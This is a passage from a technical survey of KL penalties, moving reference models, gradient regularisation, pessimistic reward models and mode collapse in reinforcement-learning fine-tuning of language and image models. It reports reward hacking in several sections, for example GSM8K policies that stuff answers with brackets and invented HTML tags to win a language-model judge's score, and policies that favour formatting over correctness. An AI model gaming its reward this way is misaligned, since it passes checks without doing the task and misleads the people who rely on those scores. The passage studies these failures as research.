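The formula describes only the end point of perfect training, and real training can reach the same proxy reward with policies of very different quality. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to the path training takes. The policy's gradient is large at the start of each stage and shrinks only after the reward has levelled off. The reward model's error on the policy's outputs shrinks along with the gradient, so the next stage begins where the reward model is more accurate. Longer stages worked better, as this explanation predicts, but they required much more compute.

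The equivalence may also have been inexact because the researchers put the KL estimate in the loss. If they used the K3 estimator, as is usual with GRPO, they penalised the reversed divergence, whose optimum has a different form. In the three-answer example, two stages with the reversed penalty at $\beta=1$ give the hack a 94% share, compared with 86% for one stage at $\beta=0.5$. This discrepancy would make resets weaken the penalty even further, so it does not explain the higher gold reward.

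### Moving references in preference training

DPO also depends on a reference model, although it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) update that model during training, using either hard or soft updates. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every $\tau$ steps. A soft update mixes the two models' parameters after every step, giving the policy a weight of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.6$, the original reference model's share falls to 1% after five steps, so the reference model lags only slightly behind the policy.

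Their explanation is that a pair influences DPO's update less as the policy comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does. Meanwhile, the probabilities of both responses often fall, which moves probability to responses outside the data, and the loss then does little to bring it back. Moving the reference restores the pair's influence. In a small artificial problem, DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, while the versions with a moving reference lowered it.

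They then trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.

| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 15.9% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, IPO | 15.9% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, KTO | 15.8% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Instruct, DPO | 33.9% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
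| Instruct, IPO | 36.1% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, KTO | 32.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, soft updates also doubled the base model's score with DPO, from 10.5% to 21.3%. The Instruct model gained only 3 points, about the margin of error.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied $\beta$ for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and measured its KL divergence from the original model. At small divergences, fixed and moving references gave similar quality. At larger divergences, quality fell with a fixed reference but reached a higher peak with a moving one. Lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference could not reproduce this peak, just as a weaker penalty could not reproduce the effect of resets in reinforcement learning.

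These improvements did not appear in Ackermann and colleagues' test, where TR-DPO and DPO differed by less than 2 points on every model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks for a moving reference to avoid. The choice of task may matter more. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries were modest. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, hard updates won 47.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 42.0%. With the 12-billion-parameter model, they won 42.0% and lost 45.6%. The large improvements come from general chat benchmarks with a GPT-4 judge, and Gorbatovski and colleagues themselves question whether such judges are suitable for comparing alignment methods.

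### Gradient regularisation

If resets help because they find places where the gradient is small, training can aim for those places directly. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL penalty and subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective. At each update, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes it again. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction makes the gradient shorter. Both calculations use the same samples, so the method requires little extra text generation.

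They argue that a proxy reward with a sharp peak gives very different scores to similar outputs. If true quality changes gradually, those scores must be wrong, so the policy should avoid such peaks. Their proof covers policies that choose continuous actions from a normal distribution, and similarity is hard to define for text. Avoiding peaks also doesn't protect against a broad region of outputs that the proxy overrates evenly, and the researchers acknowledge that their method could lead a policy into one.

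On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons for the three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the KL penalty. For the middle size, the researchers repeated the entire process twice, including reward model training. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. But the KL penalty's win rate varied from 25.1% to 38.5%, so the quality of the starting model and the reward model mattered far more than the choice between the two methods.

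### Pessimistic reward models

Another remedy corrects the reward model's overestimates before the policy can exploit them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, by Xu, Kang and colleagues, adds a second stage to reward model training. This stage takes the response that the current reward model scores highest among 64 samples and lowers its score relative to a response from the reference model. A second term keeps the scores consistent with the human comparisons, so that a response's score stays high only if the comparisons support it.

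The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on Reddit summaries, with and without a KL penalty. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to compare the resulting summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

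The policy in the last row is 114 nats from the reference model, a distance at which every performance bound is vacuous, yet its summaries are as good as those of a policy at 9.2 nats. A large KL divergence therefore does not prove reward hacking. But the pessimistic reward improved on ordinary penalised training by only 0.6 points. Its advantage was larger in writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3% against 91.8% for penalised PPO. The researchers knew the true reward for this task because it came from the model that had labelled the training data.

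Their theorem does not explain the result at 114 nats. The theorem guarantees that best-of-$n$ sampling with the pessimistic reward does almost as well as best-of-$n$ with any other reward, provided the comparisons cover the outputs the other reward would select. Best-of-64 stays within 3.2 nats of the model it samples from. The PPO policy moved much further, to outputs that probably never appeared in the pessimistic stage, and its good result is an empirical finding from a single kind of task.

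### Training without the penalty on checked answers

Developers disagree most about the KL penalty when an automatic check supplies the reward. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams removed it, and that developers who do so generally want the policy to be free to move further from the base model. The Kimi K2 team kept it to stabilise training. Stability is a separate concern from reward errors and can matter even when the check is reliable, as it did in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs.

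An experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows how much the results depend on how responses are checked. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 models with two kinds of reward. One came from a fixed rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that the models actually solved.

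| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model solved almost no problems unless something restrained it. The unrestrained models filled their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. Both rewards are automatic and use the correct answer, so neither property makes it safe to drop the penalty. That depends on whether the policy can find a wrong answer that the reward accepts. The researchers did not tune $\beta$ for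 these runs, so a smaller coefficient might have lowered the score less with the rule.

Even the rule rewarded formatting as well as correctness. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, while four formatting checks were worth up to 3 in total. Without regularisation, the smaller model optimised formatting at the expense of accuracy.

The researchers also found a decline on MATH, a harder set of problems, where correctness counted for more than format. They divided the test problems into five groups by the original model's accuracy. Without a restraint, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points in four groups between step 250 and step 1,000, and rose only in the easiest. With gradient regularisation, it rose in all five. Ackermann and colleagues interpret the decline as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy improves its average by concentrating on easy problems. Overfitting to the training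 problems could produce the same pattern but would need a different remedy.

### Forgetting other skills

Moving a policy far from its starting point can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) found that the loss of earlier abilities tracks the KL divergence on the new task, which gives developers a reason to limit the divergence even when the reward is perfect.

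This finding links forgetting to how far a policy has moved, so dropping the penalty affects forgetting only if the policy then moves further. In Lambert's run with no penalty and an automatic check, the divergence stopped rising on its own. The pessimistic reward model is more worrying because the divergence rose from 9 to 114 nats, while the win rate on summaries rose by 0.6 points. If forgetting keeps growing with divergence over that range, the policy may have become much worse at other tasks, which the win rate on summaries doesn't measure.

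A KL penalty on the new task may not be enough to prevent losses on old tasks. Ackermann and colleagues say that InstructGPT's training mix included pretraining text to prevent lower scores on standard language benchmarks. Training on an old task protects performance on it directly, whereas the penalty relies on the model's behaviour on the old and new tasks changing together.

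## Loss of diversity under a KL penalty

Reward fine-tuning can also reduce variety on the task it improves. A model that once gave several different good answers to a question may end up giving nearly the same one every time. Preserving variety is one of the standard reasons for the KL penalty, but researchers disagree about whether the penalty does so. Part of the disagreement comes from using "mode collapse" for three different problems:

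- *A concentrated optimum.* The policy that maximises the penalised objective puts almost all its probability on a few of the good answers.
- *Concentration during training.* The optimum is more varied than the policy that training produces.
- *Sameness across prompts.* Responses to different prompts converge on one style or wording.

Only a change to the objective can cure a concentrated optimum, and even that may achieve little if training stops far from the optimum.

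### Positive probability is a weak guarantee

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a common argument that the KL penalty prevents collapse. By the formula for the optimal policy, every output that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, so the paper concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula but concludes that the usual objective often has a collapsed optimum.

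An answer can have positive probability under the optimal policy and still rarely appear. Suppose two correct answers earn the same reward, and the reference model gives answer A 99 times as often as answer B. For every $\beta$, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, so ten correct responses have only about a 10% chance of including B.

Now suppose A and B start out equally likely but A scores 0.1 more. At $\beta=0.01$ the optimal policy makes A $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as B, and a hundred samples have less than a 0.5% chance of including B. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$. B's probability is still positive, but it is too small for B to appear in any practical number of samples.

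With equal rewards, the optimum adds no imbalance between the correct answers. If the reference model is right 40% of the time, B's share of all outputs rises from 0.4% to 1% as the wrong answers disappear. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure, because they call an optimum multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. Their complaint is partly about the reference model, which already gave B a low probability. With unequal rewards, the concentration is new, and whether it is harmful depends on whether the 0.1 gap reflects real quality or noise in the reward model.

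When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which answer dominates. The two answers are equally likely at the optimum if

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, the more common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, while the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two answers are equally likely under the optimal policy when $\beta=0.25/1.90\approx0.132$. At $\beta=0.15$ the more common answer is slightly more likely, at 0.10 the rarer one is more likely, and at 0.01 the rarer one is about ten billion times as likely. A single coefficient cannot balance every pair of good answers, because the required $\beta$ differs from pair to pair.

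*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also argues that the KL penalty guards against collapse. It considers training without known answers, where a response is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the model's own samples. A policy could get the maximum reward by always giving the same answer. According to one of the paper's lemmas, a policy that collapses its reasoning to do this incurs a KL penalty at least proportional to the length of the reasoning.

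The proof assumes that such a policy differs from the reference model by a minimum amount at a fixed share of positions. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment violates that assumption, because continuing its pattern of empty turns added little divergence. The penalty can also be small because the divergence is multiplied by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.001$, a divergence of 50 nats subtracts 0.05 from the reward.

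### Reverse and forward KL

Textbooks describe reverse KL, the divergence from the fitted distribution to the target, as mode-seeking, and forward KL, the opposite direction, as mass-covering. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two humps. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one hump, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. Some researchers therefore recommend a forward KL penalty to preserve variety.

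GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the illustration depends on the bell curve being too simple to match the target. A distribution with a separate adjustable probability for every output can match both humps exactly, which makes both divergences zero. Language models are much closer to this flexible case, though they don't fit perfectly.

The illustration also concerns the distance to the target, whereas the penalty measures the distance to the reference model. Changing the direction of the penalty changes the target. With the usual penalty, training minimises the reverse KL divergence to the optimal policy. With the reversed penalty, the optimum has a different form, given earlier for the K3 estimator, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training does not in general minimise a forward KL divergence to any fixed target.

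For equally rewarded answers, the direction of the KL penalty makes no difference to the optimum. If the reference model favors one answer over another by 99 to 1, that ratio stays the same under either penalty. When rewards differ, the type of KL matters more than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest in saying that variety depends primarily on $\beta$, the rewards and the reference model. The table shows how much more likely the better of two answers becomes if they start out equally likely, differ by 0.1 in reward and are the only possible outputs.

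| β | Usual penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

With a small coefficient, the reversed penalty keeps the second answer available, whereas the usual penalty eliminates it. But the reversed penalty also keeps poor answers available.

### Mode anchoring

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. In each batch it chooses as its anchor $z$ the good answer with the highest reference probability, then replaces the reward of every good answer $y$ with

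$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the example with equal rewards and a ratio of 99 to 1, A is the anchor. At $\beta=0.01$, B receives a bonus of $0.01\times\log 99=0.046$, which makes the optimum 50:50. Rewards below the threshold do not change.

The bonus exactly cancels the penalty for being rarer than the anchor, so MARA also removes the penalty's protection against rare hacks. In the three-answer programming example with $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, MARA would lower the hack's share from 91% to 43%, because it ignores how far a reward exceeds the threshold. But if the reference model gave the hack only once in a million tries, the hack's share would be 0.1% under the ordinary optimum and still 43% under MARA's.

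The exact target is also undesirable for long texts. A checker that reads only the last line accepts a correct answer after any preamble, and almost all possible preambles are meaningless, so a policy that gave every accepted text the same probability would write mostly nonsense. A short training run may stay far from this target because training rewards only texts that the policy samples.

The researchers first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for any valid reply. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across several values of $\beta$ converged to a single answer. Many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often and were as likely to give a valid reply as the runs with the ordinary penalty.

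This experiment supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. The optimum of the ordinary objective keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a policy that stops giving one of the answers has usually become more concentrated than the objective requires. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the more likely answer before training, but not all did. A run that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, because the optimum never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely.

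A second test used open-ended chat, where a learned reward model scored responses from Qwen3-1.7B. The comparison included GRPO, a similar method called RLOO, and MARA, which modified the rewards in an algorithm like RLOO.

| Model | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
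| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

With the reversed penalty, MARA gave 0.74 more distinct kinds of answer than RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference. With the usual penalty, the gain was 0.26, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Neither version recovered the variety of meaning that the model had before training. The variety of word sequences rose under every method, so someone who measured only that could have concluded that reward training makes a model more diverse.

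### Concentration caused by the updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising expected reward. They study a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, where an outcome is the final result of a response, such as a number or a graph. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then under very small gradient steps

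$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j.$$

The policy samples common outcomes more often, so their scores rise faster. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers the rest. Both correct answers earn the same reward and have an advantage of 0.7, but A's score rises at a rate of 0.14 and B's at 0.07. If we treat the wrong answers as one outcome and follow the equation until the policy is right 99% of the time, A becomes about 14 times as likely as B.

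The mechanism is real, but Sinha and colleagues overstate it when they call collapse inevitable regardless of the KL penalty or the algorithm. Their theorem omits the penalty. Adding it pulls the policy back towards the reference model's ratio, and the updates stop only at the ordinary optimum, where A is again twice as likely as B. The pull is proportional to $\beta$, so if $\beta$ is small, training may end long before the pull has any effect. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with 100 possible outputs, starting from equal probabilities. The reference model made one of two equally rewarded answers 15 times as likely as the other, and after training the policy did too.

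The loss of diversity also depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient methods cancel the factors $p_i$ and $p_j$, so the log-ratio changes at the rate $r_i-r_j$ and equally rewarded answers keep their ratio. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper describes this rule instead of the one in their theorem. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, also traces collapse to the update rule and suggests an alternative that gives only finite reinforcement.

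Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, the first reachable by 35 paths and the second by seven. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both destinations early in training, but later went to the first almost every time. If the bonus measured variety over complete paths, the best policy would choose all 42 paths equally often and reach the second destination one time in six. The trained policy was much more concentrated than that optimum.

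### Inverse-probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues' method, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by the outcome's probability to remove the advantage of common outcomes. They estimate that probability from the group of responses to the same prompt, and set a minimum for the estimate so that very rare outcomes do not receive enormous rewards.

Suppose a group of 16 responses has 12 with correct answer A, three with correct answer B and one with a wrong answer. With a minimum probability of 0.2, each A response gets a reward of $1/0.75=1.33$ and each B response gets $1/0.2=5$.

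| | Reward minus group average, GRPO | Reward minus group average, IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | +0.06 | −0.60 |
| Answer B | +0.06 | +3.06 |
| Wrong answer | −0.94 | −1.94 |

IPS-GRPO discourages A, although it is correct, because A is already too common. Without a KL penalty, and with exact probabilities, each outcome's share converges to its share of the total reward:

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

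With right-or-wrong rewards, sampling in proportion to reward gives every correct answer the same probability. With graded rewards, this can be a poor target. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand mediocre answers have a reward of 0.1 each, the policy gives the excellent answer only about 1% of the time. A KL penalty moves the policy from this target towards the reference model.

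The correction also needs outcomes that recur within a group. If all 16 responses are different essays, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so every reward grows by the same factor and the relative rewards do not change.

On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, IPS-GRPO found all four, and its error relative to the target distribution was about a ninth of GRPO's. On a four-dimensional grid, its error was only 29% lower than GRPO's.

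Both research groups also tested their methods on chemical language models that propose drug molecules, using REINVENT as the baseline. On the SYNTH task, which rewards binding strength and ease of synthesis, MARA increased the number of distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834, and IPS-GRPO increased it from 5,695 to 7,371. We cannot compare the size of these gains because REINVENT performed very differently in the two groups' tests. On a second task, ALL-AMIDE, it found 5,433 molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' test and only one in Sinha and colleagues'. MARA's molecules were no more varied in overall structure than the baseline's.

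### Variety after preference training

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared the model after supervised training on example summaries with the same model after PPO against a learned reward, with a KL penalty ($\beta=0.05$). They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied in wording, meaning and logical content, both within and across posts.

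Reward training greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. Logical variety, which the researchers measured by how often sentences contradict or imply one another, hardly changed. They found no meaningful differences for models that follow general instructions, but suspected their metrics work poorly on longer responses.

They then took one summary from each post and measured variety across posts. Reward training reduced this variety too, but by much less. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model produced about as much variety of wording and meaning across posts as the supervised model, or more, so the reward model alone cannot explain the loss.

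A KL penalty does not directly prevent outputs from becoming similar across prompts, because it compares the policy with the reference model one prompt at a time. Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its summaries for each prompt with a certain phrase, and the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any summary with that opening. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^4\approx55$, which raises its share to 74% on every prompt.

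Kirk and colleagues also trained policies with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher coefficients generally lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post, although they had expected a stronger penalty to increase variety at the expense of quality. The formula for the optimum does not readily explain this result, because a very large $\beta$ brings the optimal policy back to the supervised model, which was more varied than the reward-trained one. Something in training probably caused the loss of variety, but they did not identify it. Developers therefore cannot assume that raising $\beta$ will restore variety.

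Measures of variety can also disagree because some measure variety in a model's next-token predictions and others in its finished outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the two and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently.

### Success within many attempts

For reasoning models, a common measure of variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@100 of 63%. If training makes the model more consistent but eliminates its rare successes, pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls.

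When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}/Z(x)$, which is never below 1. Its chance of success within $k$ attempts (pass@k) is therefore at least as high as the reference model's on every training problem, for any $k$. A fall in pass@k on those problems must come from concentration during training, and on new problems it could also come from poor generalisation. If the reward includes points for format or style, however, the optimum itself can suppress correct responses that score slightly less.

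One remedy changes the trained model instead of the objective. Dang and colleagues (2025), cited by GX-Chen and colleagues, improved pass@k by combining the parameters of earlier and later versions of a model from the same run. This suggests that the earlier versions had useful variety that later training removed.

Sinha and colleagues used a stricter measure of success over many attempts, the share of a problem's valid answers that repeated sampling recovered. They tested models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems with several valid answers, all known in advance. Its three tasks ask for causal graphs that fit a set of interventions, block structures that match a view from above, and logical formulas that fit partial observations. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B with a KL penalty towards the original model. The comparison also included FlowRL, a method that aims to match the distribution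 of rewards.

| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

As more samples were drawn, the models trained with GRPO and FlowRL soon stopped producing new answers, while the model trained with IPS-GRPO continued to produce them. These differences are far larger than the variation between random seeds. But the comparison does not include the model before training, so it does not show whether GRPO reduced the variety of answers or only failed to increase it.

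The size of the gain also depends on the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability on causal graphs, and the 43.9% in the table is the best result. With a minimum probability of 0.2, recovery was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64. Groups of four reached 17.6%, barely above GRPO, probably because four samples give a very crude estimate of an answer's probability.

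These tasks suit inverse-probability scaling unusually well because each has several valid final answers that a program can tell apart. An ordinary mathematics problem has only one valid final answer, so all correct solutions count as the same outcome and receive the same factor. The method therefore cannot prevent the policy from always using the same line of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues saw this limit in their grid experiment, where the corrected policy reached both destinations but still used only a few of the paths to each.

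## Image generators: diffusion and flow models

Image generators also produce an output through a series of random choices, so KL penalties, trust regions and their bounds carry over from text. Two differences affect how informative the bounds are: an image takes perhaps ten steps instead of thousands of tokens, and many different series of steps can end in the same image.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

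A diffusion or flow model gradually turns random noise into a picture. During pretraining, a flow model receives blends of real pictures and noise and learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, called the velocity. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and takes $K$ steps in the opposite direction. Most models work on a compressed version of the picture, which is still a list of many thousands of numbers.

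The standard procedure is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, which leaves reinforcement learning no choices to make likelier or less likely. Flow-GRPO, a widely used method that applies GRPO to flow models, therefore adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the direction to compensate, so that in theory the distribution of finished images stays the same. Let $z_0$ be the starting noise and $z_K$ the finished image. The state $s_k$ consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture $z_k$, and the action is the next picture, drawn from a normal distribution:

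$$\pi(z_{k+1}\mid s_k)=\mathcal N\big(m_\pi(s_k),\ \sigma_k^2 I\big).$$

The network determines the mean $m_\pi$, and a fixed schedule determines the variance. The reward arrives only after the last step. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 10 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 14 for a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model.

### The KL divergence of one step

Suppose two policies have means $m$ and $m'$ in the same state. A sample from the first is $z=m+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the log-ratio of the two densities at $z$ is

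$$\frac{\|z-m'\|^2-\|z-m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\|m-m'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\epsilon\cdot(m-m')}{\sigma}.$$

The last term averages to zero, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|m-m'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The same formula made narrow reference policies so restrictive in the robot experiments. It gives the same value in both directions, and the training program already has both means, so it can compute the divergence without sampling or approximating over a vocabulary. The formula sums the squared differences over all the numbers in the picture. If a compressed picture has 65,536 numbers and each mean moves by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, the divergence at that step is 3.3 nats.

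### Paths and finished images

Adding up the expected divergences of the $K$ steps gives the divergence between the two policies' whole paths from noise to image. The chain rule splits it in another way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{finished images})+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths, given the finished image})\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the path divergence is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. For text the two are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. For images the path divergence can be much larger. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the usual penalty therefore acts on the sampling process and only indirectly on the images.

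A penalty on path divergence can be large even when the distribution of finished pictures does not change. Suppose a picture consists of a single number, its brightness. The starting noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The reference model multiplies it by 0.8 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.6, so the finished brightness also has mean 0 and variance 1. A new policy that multiplies by −0.8 instead produces exactly the same distribution of pictures, but its average path divergence from the reference model is $1.6^2/(2\times0.36)=3.56$ nats.

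Passaro and colleagues also point out that the best policy would avoid this waste by keeping the reference model's distribution over the paths that lead to each finished image, which would make the last term zero. Their argument requires the finished image to be independent of the starting noise, because generation always starts from the same noise distribution. In the brightness example, let the reward equal the brightness and set $\beta=1$. The best policy would raise the mean brightness by 1 under a penalty on the finished pictures, but by only 0.36 under the path penalty, because the picture still depends on its starting noise. The two optima agree if the sampler adds enough noise along the way to remove this dependence, and a method called Adjoint Matching uses this kind of noise schedule.

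A limit on the path divergence also limits the divergence between images, so every performance guarantee still holds, though it becomes looser. But many newer methods replace the path divergence with the squared difference between the two models' velocities and weight the steps by rules of thumb, which makes the connection to the divergence between images only approximate.

### An improvement bound with few steps

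Ping and colleagues adapt the bound on the surrogate's error from text to image generators by replacing tokens with denoising steps. The penalty becomes $2\xi K(K-1)\,\varepsilon^2$, where $K$ is the number of denoising steps, $\xi$ is again the largest absolute reward and $\varepsilon$ is the largest total variation at any step. (They write $(K-1)(K-2)$ because their $K$ counts the pictures along the path, including the starting noise.) The coefficient of $\xi\varepsilon^2$ is 180 for 10 steps and 364 for 14, compared with 33.5 million for a response of 4,096 tokens. They also derive a version that grows linearly with $K$, but like the average-divergence bound for text, it can never certify an improvement.

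Whether the quadratic bound is informative at the distances Flow-DPPO allows depends on the units of its divergence threshold, which is $10^{-7}$ per step in the basic version. The Flow-DPPO paper reports that one FLUX.2 model ended only 0.00017 from the original model per step, or about 0.0024 nats over 14 steps, while its score on a prompt-following test rose from 25.4% to 85.1%. By the exact bound for rewards between 0 and 1, that rise requires at least 0.79 nats. The reported divergences are therefore probably averages over the numbers in the picture rather than sums, and the threshold may be too.

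| Meaning of the threshold | KL per step (nats) | Penalty in the bound, 10 steps | Largest possible change in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the picture | 0.0000001 | 0.000006 | 0.0007 |
| Average over 65,536 numbers | 0.0066 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

In the first case, the bound could certify real improvements, which it never did for text at practical settings. In the second, the penalty is twice the largest possible improvement, though still smaller than the reward's range.

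The training procedure breaks the theorem's conditions. To save time, Ping and colleagues added noise at only three randomly chosen steps in the first half of each path and left the other steps deterministic. Any change to a deterministic step produces pictures that the rollout policy could not have produced at that step, so the total variation there is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The claimed guarantee of steady improvement therefore applies only to an idealised version of Flow-DPPO.

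### Biased ratios and one-sided clipping

Flow-GRPO enforces its trust region with PPO's clipping. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that only the lower clipping limit took effect. With samples from the rollout policy, the log-ratio at a step with divergence $\kappa$ has mean $-\kappa$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\kappa}$. The observed ratios were mostly below 1. Over a whole training run, none exceeded the upper limit, which is supposed to stop well-rewarded choices from being reinforced too far. Ratios often fell below the lower limit, but only at the last recorded step.

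The negative mean does not fully explain this, because a correctly computed ratio averages exactly 1. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, about a quarter of ratios would exceed 1.2. A likely explanation is that the program averages the log-ratio over all the numbers in the picture. Averaging divides the mean and the standard deviation by the same large number, so the exponential averages less than 1, and this bias can exceed the noise. With 65,536 numbers and a divergence of 10 nats, the averaged log-ratio has mean −0.00015 and standard deviation 0.00007. Under Flow-GRPO's limits of $1\pm0.0001$, about 78% of samples would fall below the lower limit and about one in 10,000 would exceed the upper one.

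Wang and colleagues add $\kappa$ back to the ratio's logarithm and multiply the sum by the step's noise level. The result is centred on zero and has a similar spread at every step, so the same pair of clipping limits works for all steps. They also reweight the steps, because the gradient's size varied about twentyfold along the path. After both changes, the gradient's size varied about 2.5-fold, and clipping affected high and low ratios about equally often.

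### What reward hacking does to pictures

The rewards in these experiments measure only some of the qualities that make a picture good. Wang and colleagues, and He, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *GARDO*, report how the other qualities changed during fine-tuning.

| Reward | What it measures | Damage to the pictures |
|---|---|---|
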